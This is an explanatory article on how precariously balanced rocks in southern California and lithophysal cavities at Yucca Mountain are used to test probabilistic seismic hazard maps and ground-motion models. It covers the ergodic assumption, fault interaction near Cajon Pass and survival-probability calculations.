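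Brune also drove the region's main roads looking for more precarious rocks, and documented four zones of them and seven of somewhat sturdier rocks. To check whether strong shaking topples such rocks, he searched around the sites of large historic earthquakes with binoculars and sometimes on foot. He found no zone of precarious rocks within 15 km of the places where most of the energy had been released. This is modest support for the idea that shaking topples them, because a roadside search can miss rocks, but finding such a zone would have been evidence against it.

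Geologists already studied prehistoric earthquakes by digging trenches across faults and looking for displaced layers. A trench shows when a fault slipped and how far, but a fault can also slip slowly, with little shaking. Brune argued that balanced rocks give more direct evidence of how hard the ground shook.

The maps most relevant to this dispute give the shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 2,475 years. To contradict such a value at the 5% level, a rock that would certainly fall at that shaking must have been fragile for about 7,400 years. The Victorville rocks meet this condition if they have been fragile for nearly as long as they have been exposed. *Dating previously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada* gave exposure ages of more than 10,500 years for these rocks and for others at Jacumba, near the Mexican border.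 A rock fragile for that long would have had a 1.4% chance of escaping the 2,475-year shaking, and the paper reported an apparent conflict with some commonly used maps.

Brune (2001) wrote in *Precarious Rock Constraints on Ground Motion for Historic and Pre-Historic Earthquakes* that the upper limits on shaking indicated by the rocks vary from place to place in much the same pattern as the hazard maps, but that the two differ in overall level and in the treatment of particular types of fault.

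The magnitude 7.1 Hector Mine earthquake of October 1999 provided a check on the toppling estimates when it overturned rocks at Granite Pass, near Kelso, that Brune had described in 1996. *Precarious-Rock Constraints on Ground Motion from Historic and Recent Earthquakes* (Brune, 2002) reports that a nearby instrument recorded about 0.2 g, which was consistent with his published estimates. The nearest part of the fault had last moved more than 10,000 years before, which also fitted the presumed age of the rocks. The result makes it less likely that precarious rocks in general are much sturdier than they look, but it comes from only one site, and the instrument was near the rocks, not under them.

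### A band of rocks between two faults

The Elsinore and San Jacinto faults run southeast from Riverside, roughly parallel and about 35 km apart. Midway between them is a strip of precarious and semi-precarious rocks about 120 km long and 5 km wide. Science News' *Shaken but Not Stirred* reports at least 60 formations, all at least 14 km from the nearest fault. Brune, Anooshehpoor and Purvance (2006), in *Band of Precariously Balanced Rocks Between the Elsinore and San Jacinto, California*, attributed this arrangement to many large earthquakes on both faults. Shaking weakens with distance, and the middle of the strip is where the ground between the faults is farthest from both.

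The team estimated quasi-static toppling accelerations of 0.32 ± 0.10 g from photographs and field tests. In the field tests, they pull on a boulder with cables and winches and measure its resistance as it tilts, which locates its hidden points of contact without toppling it. The accelerations needed to topple the boulders in an earthquake fell in the same range, provided the ground moved as it did in the 1999 Izmit earthquake in Turkey and the 2002 Denali earthquake in Alaska. If the pulses of ground motion were shorter, the boulders' survival would set a looser upper limit on past shaking.

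These values are close to the median shaking that ground-motion models gave for a magnitude 7 earthquake on either fault, somewhat below the level one standard deviation above the median, and far below the values on the 2%-in-50-years maps. Agreement with the median is a problem for a model with a wide scatter, because if the rocks fall at about the median, half of all magnitude 7 earthquakes should topple them. Field studies suggest about 40 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more on the region's faults in 10,000 years. If only ten of them reached magnitude 7 close enough to matter, and each was an independent draw, the chance that all ten stayed below the median is about one in a thousand.

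The sixty rocks are not independent tests, because an earthquake that shakes one hard will probably shake its neighbours hard too. Their number does make it unlikely that they all survived by chance in how they rocked, since an unusual sequence of pulses that spares one boulder would not necessarily spare another of a different size and shape.

Science News reported the finding as showing that no recent earthquake on these faults had exceeded magnitude 7. The rocks' survival alone does not establish this. It limits how strong the shaking could have been, and inferring a limit on magnitude from that requires a ground-motion model. If the model overestimates the shaking from a magnitude 7.3 earthquake, such an earthquake could have happened without toppling the rocks.

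The rocks also provide evidence about earthquakes away from known faults. Map-makers allow for these earthquakes because unidentified faults sometimes rupture, as in the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake of 1994. Mark Petersen of the US Geological Survey (USGS) told Science News that the balanced rocks suggested there were no unknown active faults near the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults. Brune, Biasi and colleagues later proposed, in the conference abstract *Assumed Background Seismicity as a Partial Explanation for Discrepancies*, that these assumed earthquakes partly explain the mismatch between the rocks and the 2008 maps at several Californian sites. A moderate earthquake directly under a site can shake it harder than a great one 15 km away, so assuming even a low rate of such earthquakes can raise the mapped shaking at long return periods.

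### Scatter between places and scatter over time

Anderson and Brune thought a larger part of the mismatch came from how hazard analysts use scatter. The standard deviation in a ground-motion model comes mostly from a few well-recorded earthquakes, each measured at many stations, so it mainly describes how shaking differs from one place to another. In a PSHA, analysts use the same number to describe how shaking at a single place differs from one earthquake to the next. Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, called this step the ergodic assumption, after the mathematical term for a process whose variation in space matches its variation over time.

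The assumption would be correct if every earthquake reshuffled the differences between places. Many of the differences are permanent, however. Waves from the same stretch of fault cross the same rock on their way to a site, and the ground at the site stays the same. A site that shook less than average in one earthquake for these reasons will probably shake less than average in the next. The analyst doesn't know in advance which sites those are, but that is ignorance about a fixed fact, or epistemic uncertainty. Only changes in the earthquake source from one rupture to the next belong in the aleatory variability. If the two parts are independent, they combine as

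σ_T² = σ_A² + σ_E²,

where σ_T is the total standard deviation, σ_A the aleatory part and σ_E the epistemic part, all in natural logarithms of PGA.

Anderson and Brune's conference paper *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* summarises the argument and illustrates it with a site 15 km from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes. The median PGA is 0.36 g and σ_T is 0.43. An idealised rock at the site falls whenever PGA exceeds 0.4 g, and the fault produces 50 earthquakes, about as many as the San Andreas fault produces in 10,000 years. The table shows how the result depends on σ_A when σ_T stays the same. The middle row uses a σ_A of 0.15 because Anderson and Brune suspected that the true value for large earthquakes was below that.

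| Aleatory part σ_A | Epistemic part σ_E | Median of the largest PGA in 50 earthquakes | Chance that the rock survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.93 g | about 6 in a trillion |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 g | about 30% |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.36 g | 60% |

In every row, any one earthquake has a 40% chance of exceeding 0.4 g. In the first row, the rock survives only if the shaking happens to stay below 0.4 g in 50 separate earthquakes. In the last row, every earthquake shakes the site identically, so the rock survives them all if that shaking is below 0.4 g. A century of instrumental records would hardly distinguish these cases, because it would include at most one great earthquake, but they differ enormously over the lifetime of a balanced rock.

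Comparing the rocks with hazard maps leads to the same conclusion. The 1996 USGS map gave 1.2 to 1.6 g close to major faults for a return period of 2,475 years, and two other maps from the mid-1990s gave similar values. In 1999 Brune examined rocks along a line running away from the San Andreas fault near Palmdale. One of them, at Lovejoy Buttes, about 15 km from the fault, would fall at a little over 0.4 g. A 2024 study covered the same area. The rocks on this line would topple at accelerations near the average predicted for a magnitude 8 earthquake. Maps that Steven Wesnousky made in 1986 fitted the rocks reasonably well. In the Mojave, his maps differed from the later ones mainly because he used only the average shaking at each distance and left out the scatter.

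Shaking at similar distances does vary, so hazard analysts still have reason to include the scatter that Wesnousky left out. Dropping the ergodic assumption leaves the average hazard over all sites almost unchanged for short periods. It treats the scatter as differences between sites, so that in every great earthquake the same places shake weakly and the same others shake strongly. A surviving rock is then good evidence that its site is one that shakes weakly. For a town on ground without balanced rocks, the hazard estimate may stay the same or rise.

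Later work supports a small σ_A. Biasi, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Ground Motion Prediction Constraints and Hazard Curve Evaluation in Southern California*, plotted rocks by their distance from the San Andreas fault and found them consistent with the median shaking on hard rock in earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 to 8.0. They put the variation between earthquakes below about 0.2 and noted that other researchers had also found small values from repeated recordings at the same stations. They also found that most rocks did not contradict the hazard curves at a return period of 475 years, but many did at 2,475 years. Assuming too much scatter would produce this pattern, because scatter most affects estimates of rare, strong shaking. If the median were far too high, the disagreement should already appear at 475 years.

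Glenn Biasi told High Country News that shaking on hard bedrock doesn't exceed about 0.35 g even in very large earthquakes. He based this on a couple of dozen rocks within 10 miles of the San Andreas that would fall at about that level but had stood through some 50 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. The rocks don't support so general a conclusion, because hard-rock sites that shook at 0.6 g would have lost their precarious boulders and could not be in his sample.

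### From maps to individual models

By 2007 Purvance, Brune and Anooshehpoor could compare the rocks with hazard estimates using probabilities of toppling instead of rough accelerations, and they reported in American Scientist that substantial disagreement often remained near major faults. Testing a whole map cannot show which part of it is wrong, but they traced part of the disagreement to the ground-motion models in the USGS maps, including one that Norman Abrahamson and Walter Silva had published in 1997. Recent earthquakes in Turkey, Taiwan and Alaska had shaken the ground near the fault less than those models predicted. Abrahamson and others were already working on replacements that predicted weaker shaking close to faults.

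Abrahamson then co-wrote *Consistency of Precariously Balanced Rocks with Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates in Southern California* with Purvance, Brune and John Anderson (Purvance, Brune and colleagues, 2008). In 2010, participants at a workshop in Reno drew up recommendations to the USGS on using fragile features in the national maps (Anderson, Brune and colleagues, 2011, *Workshop Report*).

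*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA* tested the NGA-West2 ground-motion models, together with the statewide earthquake forecast UCERF3, against 20 dated rocks. None of the ground-motion models was consistent with the survival of all 20. The study rejected one model, I14, which conflicted with more rocks than any other. Removing it lowered the mean shaking at a return period of 2,475 years by 2 to 7% and narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th fractiles by 10 to 36%.

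The small change in the mean does not measure the remaining error. The team removed the worst model, but the models it kept also failed for some rocks. If all the models share a flaw, such as too much scatter over time or a forecast that overestimates how often earthquakes occur, removing them one at a time cannot correct it.

### Thirty-six boulders near Cajon Pass

The most puzzling balanced rocks are granite boulders as large as cars and houses in the western San Bernardino Mountains, near Silverwood Lake and Grass Valley. They stand only 7 to 10 km from the San Andreas or San Jacinto fault, whereas in the Mojave, Brune usually found none within about 15 km of the San Andreas.

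*Reconciling Precariously Balanced Rocks (PBRs) with Large Earthquakes on the San Andreas* (Grant Ludwig, Brune and colleagues, 2015) covers a study of 36 precariously balanced rocks. *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* (Morton, 2015) gives beryllium-10 exposure ages of 10,000 to 18,000 years for most of them, so they should have been through 50 to 100 earthquakes large enough to break the ground surface. The researchers estimated the rocks' strength from their shapes, from tilt tests in the field and from three-dimensional models on shake tables, using more than one method on the same rock where they could.

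They then compared these strengths with the shaking that the USGS, using its ShakeMap program, had calculated for three scenarios. One reconstructs the 1857 Fort Tejon earthquake, of magnitude 7.9. The other two are hypothetical earthquakes, one of magnitude 7.8 on the southern San Andreas and a smaller one, of magnitude 7.4, near San Bernardino. According to the Seismological Society of America's announcement, *Precariously balanced rocks suggest San Jacinto, San Andreas may have ruptured together* (2015), the scenarios and the national hazard maps implied that all 36 rocks should have fallen long ago.

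The 1857 scenario is the clearest of these tests because it barely depends on the age of the rocks, requiring only that they were about as fragile in 1857 as they are today. However, it covers only one earthquake, and the shaking in any one earthquake may be much weaker than predicted. Weak shaking in 1857 would not be enough to explain why the rocks are still standing, because they must also have survived dozens of earlier earthquakes.

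After a decade of work, the researchers concluded that the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults must interact. The San Jacinto splits from the San Andreas near Cajon Pass, and a rupture that starts on one may jump to the other. Julian Lozos, one of the researchers, said in Live Science's *Why 10,000-Year-Old Gravity-Defying Rocks Haven't Toppled* that for rocks to stand so close to the San Andreas, nearby earthquakes must have been infrequent or released little energy. Simulations show that interaction between faults can weaken shaking in some places and strengthen it in others. Lisa Grant Ludwig cautioned that the data pointed towards joint ruptures but did not prove them.

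Evidence for joint ruptures has since become much stronger. Lozos (2016), in *A case for historic joint rupture*, argued that the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults probably slipped together in 1812. Geologists led by Alba Rodríguez Padilla then dug a trench across a small fault between the two, which should move only when both rupture in the same earthquake. They found three such movements in the past 2,000 years, compared with 15 known earthquakes on the San Andreas and 13 on the San Jacinto, according to UC Davis' *Evidence for Shared Earthquakes Between San Andreas and San Jacinto Faults*. In their simulations, the two faults could have ruptured together in 1812 but not in 1857. Live Science's *'The system is critically stressed'* described in 2026 a stress model by Liliane Burkhard and colleagues that treats Cajon Pass as a gate, letting ruptures through when the stresses on the two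 faults are similar.

These findings confirm that joint ruptures happen, but such ruptures seem too rare to explain the boulders' survival on their own. Only 20 to 23% of the earthquakes were shared. If the same proportion held for 50 earthquakes over 10,000 years, about 40 were ordinary ruptures of a single fault. Even if shared ruptures never toppled a given boulder and each ordinary one had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the boulder's chance of surviving would be only 1.5%. For the explanation to work, the junction must also weaken the shaking from earthquakes that stay on one fault, including the 1857 rupture, which ended at Cajon Pass. This is possible, but the trench evidence does not test it.

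### What else could have kept the boulders standing

The 2015 explanation is one of several, and more than one may be true. They make different predictions about where fragile rocks will be found and what further measurements will show.

| Explanation | Where unexpectedly fragile rocks should stand | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults interact near Cajon Pass | Near the junction, and not along straight stretches of fault | Simulations in which both joint and single-fault ruptures leave these sites weakly shaken |
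| Models give too much median shaking close to faults | At most suitable sites near large faults | Recordings of large earthquakes on hard rock within 10 km |
| Scatter lies mostly between sites | At some sites, with suitable outcrops nearby that have lost theirs | Instruments at the same sites showing similar deviations in repeated earthquakes |
| Local ground weakens the shaking | Only on the outcrops with this property | Recordings on the boulder outcrops and on ordinary rock nearby |
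| Rocks are younger or sturdier than they seem | Anywhere, including far from faults | New ages at the contacts and better tests of toppling |

An error in the ages would have to be very large to explain the boulders' survival. Even if they had been fragile for only 1,000 years instead of 10,000, they would have faced five to ten large earthquakes, and a boulder with an even chance of falling in each would have a 0.1 to 3% chance of surviving them all. There is more room for error in the toppling strength, since the quasi-static threshold can greatly understate it for boulders this big. The team used several methods on some of the boulders, which makes a gross error less likely, but shake-table tests on models don't settle how the real contacts behave.

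Stirling, Anooshehpoor and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of the Site Conditions of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, had already looked for unusual ground conditions in the Mojave. They recorded 56 small earthquakes (magnitude 3.5 to 4.8) at two sites with balanced rocks and compared them with recordings from three stations on ordinary rock. The balanced-rock sites shook slightly more than the others at frequencies above about 4 cycles a second, and considerably less at lower frequencies. Since peak ground acceleration depends mainly on the high frequencies, the researchers concluded that site conditions did not appear to explain why the rocks were standing where maps gave high accelerations.

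Their conclusion is sound for PGA, but large boulders topple under the long pushes of low-frequency shaking, which the sites weakened. A site could therefore reach the PGA on the map without its boulders toppling. The recordings don't rule out a role for site conditions, at least in the Mojave. They also come from small earthquakes, and nobody had made the same comparison for a magnitude 7.8 rupture at those sites.

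The location of the Mojave rocks counts against fault interaction as a general explanation. Victorville and Lovejoy Buttes also have rocks that conflict with the maps, and Lovejoy Buttes faces the San Andreas near Palmdale, well northwest of the junction at Cajon Pass. Something else must have preserved those rocks, and it may have helped preserve the 36 boulders too. The explanation that the maps assumed too much scatter, perhaps together with models that overestimated shaking near faults, would apply at all of these sites. Fault interaction would then have to explain only why the San Bernardino rocks stand so much closer to the faults than the others do.

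A special feature of the local fault geometry is still a plausible explanation there. The Brunes found another cluster of surprisingly fragile rocks by the San Jacinto fault, at a step-over, where the fault breaks off and continues about four miles to the west. James Brune thinks such a gap stops strong waves from one segment continuing into the next. According to High Country News, California's 2014 hazard maps include this result. Biasi and colleagues later found that the magnitudes UCERF3 gives for probable earthquakes on the northern San Jacinto fault are also inconsistent with nearby rocks.

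John Anderson, who was not part of the 2015 study, told Morton that more instruments around the boulders would let researchers test the ground-motion models against recordings. Small earthquakes are frequent enough that researchers could learn within years whether the sites consistently shake less than expected. They would learn much less about ruptures jumping between faults, because a small earthquake involves only a short piece of one fault. Distinguishing that explanation from the others will probably require a large earthquake nearby, or simulations realistic enough to substitute for one.

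### Where balanced rocks are missing

Brune saw that an absence of precarious rocks might raise an estimate of hazard, whereas a standing rock can only lower it. He noted in 2001 and 2002 that northwestern San Diego County and southwestern Orange County, between the Elsinore and Newport–Inglewood faults, seemed to have no precarious rocks, although earlier studies gave reason to expect them. He suggested that earthquakes on unrecognised or only recently recognised faults had shaken them down. Other researchers had just proposed that the area contained blind thrusts, sloping faults that are easy to overlook because they don't reach the surface.

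The reasoning depends on erosion, which, according to Grant Ludwig and colleagues, continually exposes more boulders and leaves some of them precarious. An area with the right rock and weathering should therefore have precarious rocks unless something removes them. Brune's 1996 search around historic earthquakes supports this, since he found no zones of precarious rocks close to the strongest energy release.

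The inference from absence is much weaker than the one from survival, because a landscape can lack balanced rocks for many other reasons. The fractures may be too closely spaced to leave large blocks, the stone may crumble before it becomes precarious, or soil may still surround the boulders. People also topple balanced rocks, and Purvance, Brune and Anooshehpoor write in American Scientist that they tried to do so when they were younger. Searchers may also have missed some.

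Bayes' rule shows how much these alternatives matter. Suppose that before the search, a geologist thinks there is a 20% probability that a hidden fault has shaken an area strongly, and assumes that such shaking would certainly have removed all its precarious rocks. If 5% of areas without strong shaking also lack such rocks, finding none raises the probability to 83%. The probability rises to only 45% if 30% of those areas lack them, and to 26% if 70% do. The percentage of areas without strong shaking that lack precarious rocks therefore needs to be measured, and Brune had no measured value for it.

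Even if geologists could confidently infer past strong shaking from an absence of precarious rocks, they would learn little about how often it occurs. One earthquake can clear a hillside, which then stays bare until erosion produces new precarious rocks. Without knowing how long that takes, a geologist cannot tell an area that shakes strongly every 500 years from one that did so once, 3,000 years ago. Brune's suggestion is therefore more useful as a reason to look for faults in the area than as a source of numbers for a hazard map. The Precarious Rock Archive of the Southern California Earthquake Center gives the locations and estimated strengths of standing rocks. To test the suggestion, geologists would also need a matching survey of suitable outcrops that have no precarious rocks.

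## Yucca Mountain: testing the hazard curve against rocks and cavities that survived

The balanced rocks of southern California test estimates of shaking that should recur every few thousand years. The estimates for Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, covered much rarer shaking. The US Department of Energy planned to bury high-level nuclear waste inside the mountain, and its analysts considered shaking with an annual rate as low as 10⁻⁸, or a one-in-10,000 chance during the repository's 10,000-year lifetime. At that rate, the mean hazard curve of the 1998 PSHA gives a PGV of 13 m/s, because its ground-motion models have no upper limit. To test such values, scientists looked for natural structures that much weaker shaking would already have broken.

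They found two kinds. About 100 balanced rocks and stacks of rocks stand on the mountain's steep west face, and 12.8-million-year-old gas cavities called lithophysae lie deep inside, in the layers of tuff that would hold most of the waste. The cavities range from about 1 cm to nearly 2 m across and take up 10 to 30% of the rock, which weakens it considerably. Baker and colleagues used both kinds to develop a full survival test. At the end of a five-year research programme, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues applied the test to more features in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (2013). The two teams shared several members.

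### Cavities that should have failed nearly sixty times

The test needs a fragility function for the cavities. Engineers on the repository project compressed 19 large cores of the tuff and calculated the shear strain, a measure of distortion, at which each failed. Most values lay between 0.10 and 0.25%, with 0.16% taken as the most likely. The engineers then simulated earthquake waves travelling through the mountain to find the PGV that would produce these strains. They used two sets of rock properties because the result depends on how the tuff responds to strong shaking. With the weaker set, which Baker and colleagues use in their main example, damage begins at a PGV of about 1 m/s and is practically certain by 2.3 m/s.

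To calculate r, here the yearly rate of damaging shaking, the analyst divides PGV into narrow bands. The yearly rate of shaking in each band is the difference between the hazard curve's values at the band's two ends. The analyst multiplies that rate by the chance of damage at that level of shaking, then adds up the results for all the bands.

The table shows the sum with only three bands. Its rates and probabilities are invented, but they add up to the total that Baker and colleagues obtained from the real curves.

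| PGV | Occurrences per million years | Chance of damage | Damaging events per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 m/s | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 m/s | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Above 2.0 m/s | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

So r is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The 1998 mean curve implies an average of 57.6 damaging events over 12.8 million years, and the chance of having none, (1 − r)ᵀ, is about 10⁻²⁵.

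A chance that small rules out the mean curve but doesn't show how wrong it is. To find out, Baker and colleagues multiply every rate on the hazard curve by the same factor α, which multiplies r by α too. They then look for the value of α at which the cavities would have had a 5% chance of survival:

(1 − αr)ᵀ = 0.05, so α = (1 − 0.05^(1/T))/r, which is very nearly 3/(rT).

With rT = 57.6, α is about 1/19, so the 1998 mean rates would have to be about 19 times lower for the cavities to have even a 5% chance of surviving.

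### Placing the result on the graph

The factor of 19 does not apply to the whole hazard curve. The cavities would have survived any amount of shaking at 10 cm/s, so their condition does not show how often such weak shaking occurs. Baker and colleagues find the part of the curve that the cavities do test by calculating how much each PGV contributes to r. In the invented table, half of the 4.5 damaging events come from PGVs below 1.75 m/s, the middle of the second band. In the real calculation, the halfway point is 1.67 m/s.

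Baker and colleagues plot the unexceeded ground motion at this median PGV and at the height of the scaled-down hazard curve there, which is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year for the cavities. If a hazard curve of the same shape passes through the point, the feature has a 5% chance of surviving to the present. The chance is lower if the curve passes above it. They also mark the range of PGVs that accounts for the middle half of the failures, because a feature tests a stretch of the curve and not just one value.

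The median is usually lower than the PGV that has an even chance of breaking the feature, because weaker shaking is much more common. The two values are close for a brittle feature, which goes from safe to broken over a narrow range of PGV.

The point's position depends on the slope of the original hazard curve, not its height. Doubling every rate on the curve would halve α and leave the point in the same place. To test the effect of slope, Baker and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 5th-fractile curve, which is much steeper than the mean curve and therefore makes high PGVs rarer relative to low ones. The point moved to a lower PGV and a higher rate, but it stayed close to a line following the general slope of the curves, so the assessment remained consistent.

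Researchers had previously used a simpler rule, plotting a feature at the PGV with a 95% chance of breaking it and a rate of one divided by its age. For the cavities and the balanced rock Matt-cubed, the new points are not significantly different from the old ones, so the finding does not depend on the more elaborate calculation. The full method is more useful when a feature lies close to the curve or its fragility has changed over time.

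### Matt-cubed and its unknown history

Matt-cubed, a freestanding boulder on the west face of Yucca Mountain, is the least stable of nine rocks and stacks whose fragility Matthew Purvance and colleagues calculated in 2009. Two complications make it harder to use as evidence than the cavities.

The first is that its chance of toppling depends on both PGA and PGV. A hazard analysis gives the rate of each separately, but not how often a certain PGA and a certain PGV occur in the same earthquake. Baker and colleagues fill this gap with recordings from rock sites within 20 km of earthquakes. The ratio PGA/PGV, measured in units of 1/s, depends mainly on the magnitude M:

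average of ln(PGA/PGV) = 6.08 − 0.534M − 0.074(M − 6.07)²,

with a standard deviation of 0.49. For a PGV of 30 cm/s, this formula gives a typical PGA of 0.54 g in a magnitude 6 earthquake and 0.30 g in a magnitude 7 earthquake. Matt-cubed has about an even chance of falling at 0.5 g even if PGV is small. At the same PGV, then, the smaller earthquake is more likely to topple it.

The hazard analysis also gives the share of the shaking at each PGV that comes from earthquakes of each magnitude. For each PGV, the analyst averages the rock's toppling probability over the PGAs that could accompany it, and then over the magnitudes that could have caused it. This gives a fragility function that depends only on PGV, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for the cavities. The method assumes that each magnitude's share stays the same when the analyst scales down the hazard curve.

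The second complication is that erosion made Matt-cubed fragile gradually, while the cavities have hardly changed since the tuff cooled. Baker and colleagues describe the rock's strength by the PGV that has a 50% chance of toppling it, and compare four possible histories of that strength.

| History | Strength over time | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithm falls in a straight line from 500 cm/s to 20 cm/s | Exposed 200,000 years ago |
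| 2 | Same start and end, but the rock stays strong for longer | Exposed 200,000 years ago |
| 3 | As weak as today throughout, immovable before | Fragile for 70,000 years |
| 4 | As weak as today throughout, immovable before | Fragile for 15,000 years |

The starting strength of 500 cm/s comes from underground nuclear tests at nearby Pahute Mesa, where shaking of about that strength shattered cliffs. The first two histories level off 15,000 years ago, on the assumption that a warmer, drier climate slowed erosion from then on.

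When fragility changes over time, the sum of the yearly toppling rates replaces rT in the survival formula. Under the first two histories, the boulder was in very little danger of toppling until about 100,000 years ago, even though it had already been exposed for about 100,000 years by then.

The fragility age strongly affected the result. Because α is nearly 3/(rT), reducing the age from 70,000 to 15,000 years cuts the required reduction in the hazard curve by a factor of 4.7. The shape of the decline hardly mattered, and the first two histories gave nearly identical points. Both points lie at a higher PGV than those for constant fragility because toppling the rock would have taken stronger shaking during most of its existence. Baker and colleagues caution that other features might be more sensitive to the shape of the decline.

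The two ages differ because they come from different dating methods. Hanks and colleagues report chlorine-36 exposure ages of 84,000 years for the top of Matt-cubed and 58,000 years for the bedrock surface it stands on. They infer that it was freestanding about 58,000 years ago and put its fragility age at 50,000 to 70,000 years. Varnish on the mountain's balanced rocks is only 12,000 to 17,000 years old. Because varnish can start forming late, they treat 15,000 years as an absolute minimum. They add that the exposure ages are probably closer to maximum fragility ages, because erosion kept weakening the rocks.

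### Rocks and cavities against the 1998 mean curve

Hanks and colleagues repeated the calculation for five balanced rocks and stacks, and for the cavities with each set of rock properties. The "reduction" in the table is the number by which the 1998 mean rates must be divided to give the feature a 5% chance of survival. The last column shows what the reduction would be if the rocks had been fragile for only 15,000 years, scaling it in proportion to age.

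| Feature | Fragility age (years) | PGV tested | Reduction | Reduction at 15,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt-cubed | 50,000–70,000 | 13 cm/s | 21–30 | 6 |
| Tripod | 60,000–75,000 | 22 cm/s | 22–27 | 5 |
| Nichole | 180,000–200,000 or more | 31 cm/s | 35–39 | 3 |
| Whitney | 60,000–75,000 or more | 22 cm/s | 12–15 | 3 |
| Len | 63,000–77,000 | 16 cm/s | 5–7 | 1.3 |
| Cavities, weaker tuff | 12 million | 167 cm/s | 18 | – |
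| Cavities, stronger tuff | 12 million | 275 cm/s | 2.7 | – |

The reduction for the weaker tuff is 18 instead of 19 because Hanks and colleagues rounded the age down to 12 million years. They give all PGVs at the depth of the repository, where they estimate that shaking is 0.6 times as strong as at the surface. An error in that ratio would shift the rocks' points sideways on the graph, but not the cavities' points.

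Every feature lies below the 1998 mean curve. For Matt-cubed, the curve implies a toppling rate of about 0.0013 a year (once in 800 years), even though the boulder has probably been fragile for more than 50,000 years. Hanks and colleagues say the points sit well below the curve unless the rocks have been fragile for only 15,000 years, as the varnish ages suggest. But even then, all five would lie below it if their fragility had stayed constant. Matt-cubed and Tripod would still be clearly inconsistent with the curve, and only Len, with a survival chance of about 2%, would be close to consistent with it.

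The two kinds of evidence test different parts of the hazard curve. According to Baker and colleagues, the rocks constrain it at PGVs of 10 to 30 cm/s and annual rates of 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The cavities constrain it at PGVs about ten times higher and rates about a hundred times lower. Their uncertainties are also largely separate, because the boulder evidence depends on exposure ages and the cavity evidence on the strength of the tuff. Agreement between them is therefore much better evidence than five more boulders on the same cliff would be. However, they agree only on the direction of the error, and the curve between the two tested parts could have a different error.

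A single prehistoric earthquake provides a weaker test. The Solitario Canyon fault, at the foot of the west face, ruptured about 77,000 years ago. Purvance's team simulated the effect of possible versions of this earthquake on the nine rocks and stacks, and the most destructive version toppled five of them. But Hanks and colleagues estimate that only two balanced rocks on the mountain were probably already fragile at the time. One of these, Doozy, has no calculated fragility function, and the other, Nichole, fell only in the most destructive version. The simulated shaking was also probably too strong, because two-dimensional calculations give PGVs about 1.5 times as high as three-dimensional ones.

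### Why the 1998 curve was probably too high

Baker and colleagues think the most likely cause is the ground-motion models of the time. Models published ten years later, based on many more recordings of large earthquakes at close range, predict lower PGVs and less scatter. Hanks and colleagues attribute the difference at the higher rates, which the balanced rocks test, mainly to the newer models' lower medians. At the lowest rates, they find that the spread between the experts' medians and the large scatter that some experts assumed both raised the curve.

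Stamatakos (2017), in *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a contractor's report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how analysts built the 1998 curve. Six teams characterised the earthquake sources, and seven individual experts estimated the ground motion. The ground-motion estimates contributed more uncertainty than the sources did. Stamatakos particularly emphasises the ergodic assumption, which Anderson and Brune had criticised in 1999.

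Dropping this assumption lowers the mean curve only if data, such as the survival of old features, show that the site shakes less than average, or if analysts reduce the total scatter.

Hanks and colleagues use a simple model to show how much lower the hazard could be. They assume that one earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more strikes on the nearby faults every 30,000 years, and they estimate its shaking from 125 recordings of comparable earthquakes within 15 km. Adjusted to the repository depth, these recordings have a median PGV of 12.5 cm/s and a standard deviation of 0.70 in natural logarithms. In this model, PGV exceeds 1 m/s about once in 20 million years. Even if shaking that strong always broke the cavities, they would have had about a 50% chance of surviving for 12.8 million years.

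This model omits smaller and more distant earthquakes, which matter more for the balanced rocks. A second model combines one of the 1998 source models with the medians of four ground-motion models published in 2008. It includes more earthquakes of about magnitude 6, and its hazard curve still lies well below the 1998 median curve. Neither simple model includes epistemic uncertainty, so they should be compared only with that median. They show that a lower curve is plausible, but they don't replace a full PSHA.

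### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The choice of a 5% threshold matters little. For the cavities in the weaker tuff, a 1% threshold would require reducing the rates 12.5-fold and a 10% threshold 25-fold, compared with 19-fold at 5%. For the stronger tuff, the reductions are 1.8-fold and 3.5-fold, so the mean curve fails in all four cases. Baker and colleagues also note that the threshold applies to a single feature, so with about 100 fragile features on the mountain, the mean curve is even less likely to be right. They did not calculate the joint probability, which is not the product of the separate probabilities because the rocks are not independent tests.

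The fixed shape of the scaled curve is a more serious simplification. Dividing every rate by 19 assumes that all shaking, weak and strong, is 19 times rarer than the analysts thought. If they instead overestimated the scatter, the true curve is steeper than the 1998 curve, and the error is small for common shaking and large for rare shaking. The scaled curve is then reliable only near the PGVs that the feature tests. The cavities test it at 167 cm/s, so a designer who used it at 10 cm/s would be relying only on its assumed shape.

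The reduction in rates can also overstate the error in shaking. On the 1998 mean curve, the rate falls tenfold as PGV rises from 3 to 6.5 m/s. If the slope is about the same near 1.7 m/s, dividing the rates by 19 is equivalent to dividing the PGVs by about 2.7. Ground-motion models that overestimated PGV by that factor at such rare levels would be enough to explain the result for the weaker tuff.

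The evidence from the cavities depends most on the strength of the rock. With the stronger set of rock properties, damage begins at a PGV between 1.7 and 4.8 m/s, and the cavities' chance of survival under the mean curve rises from 10⁻²⁵ to about 0.0003. That still contradicts the curve, but the curve would pass at the 5% level if the tuff could withstand a PGV about 40% higher than these values. The engineers had no clear reason to prefer either set of properties, so they gave them equal weight.

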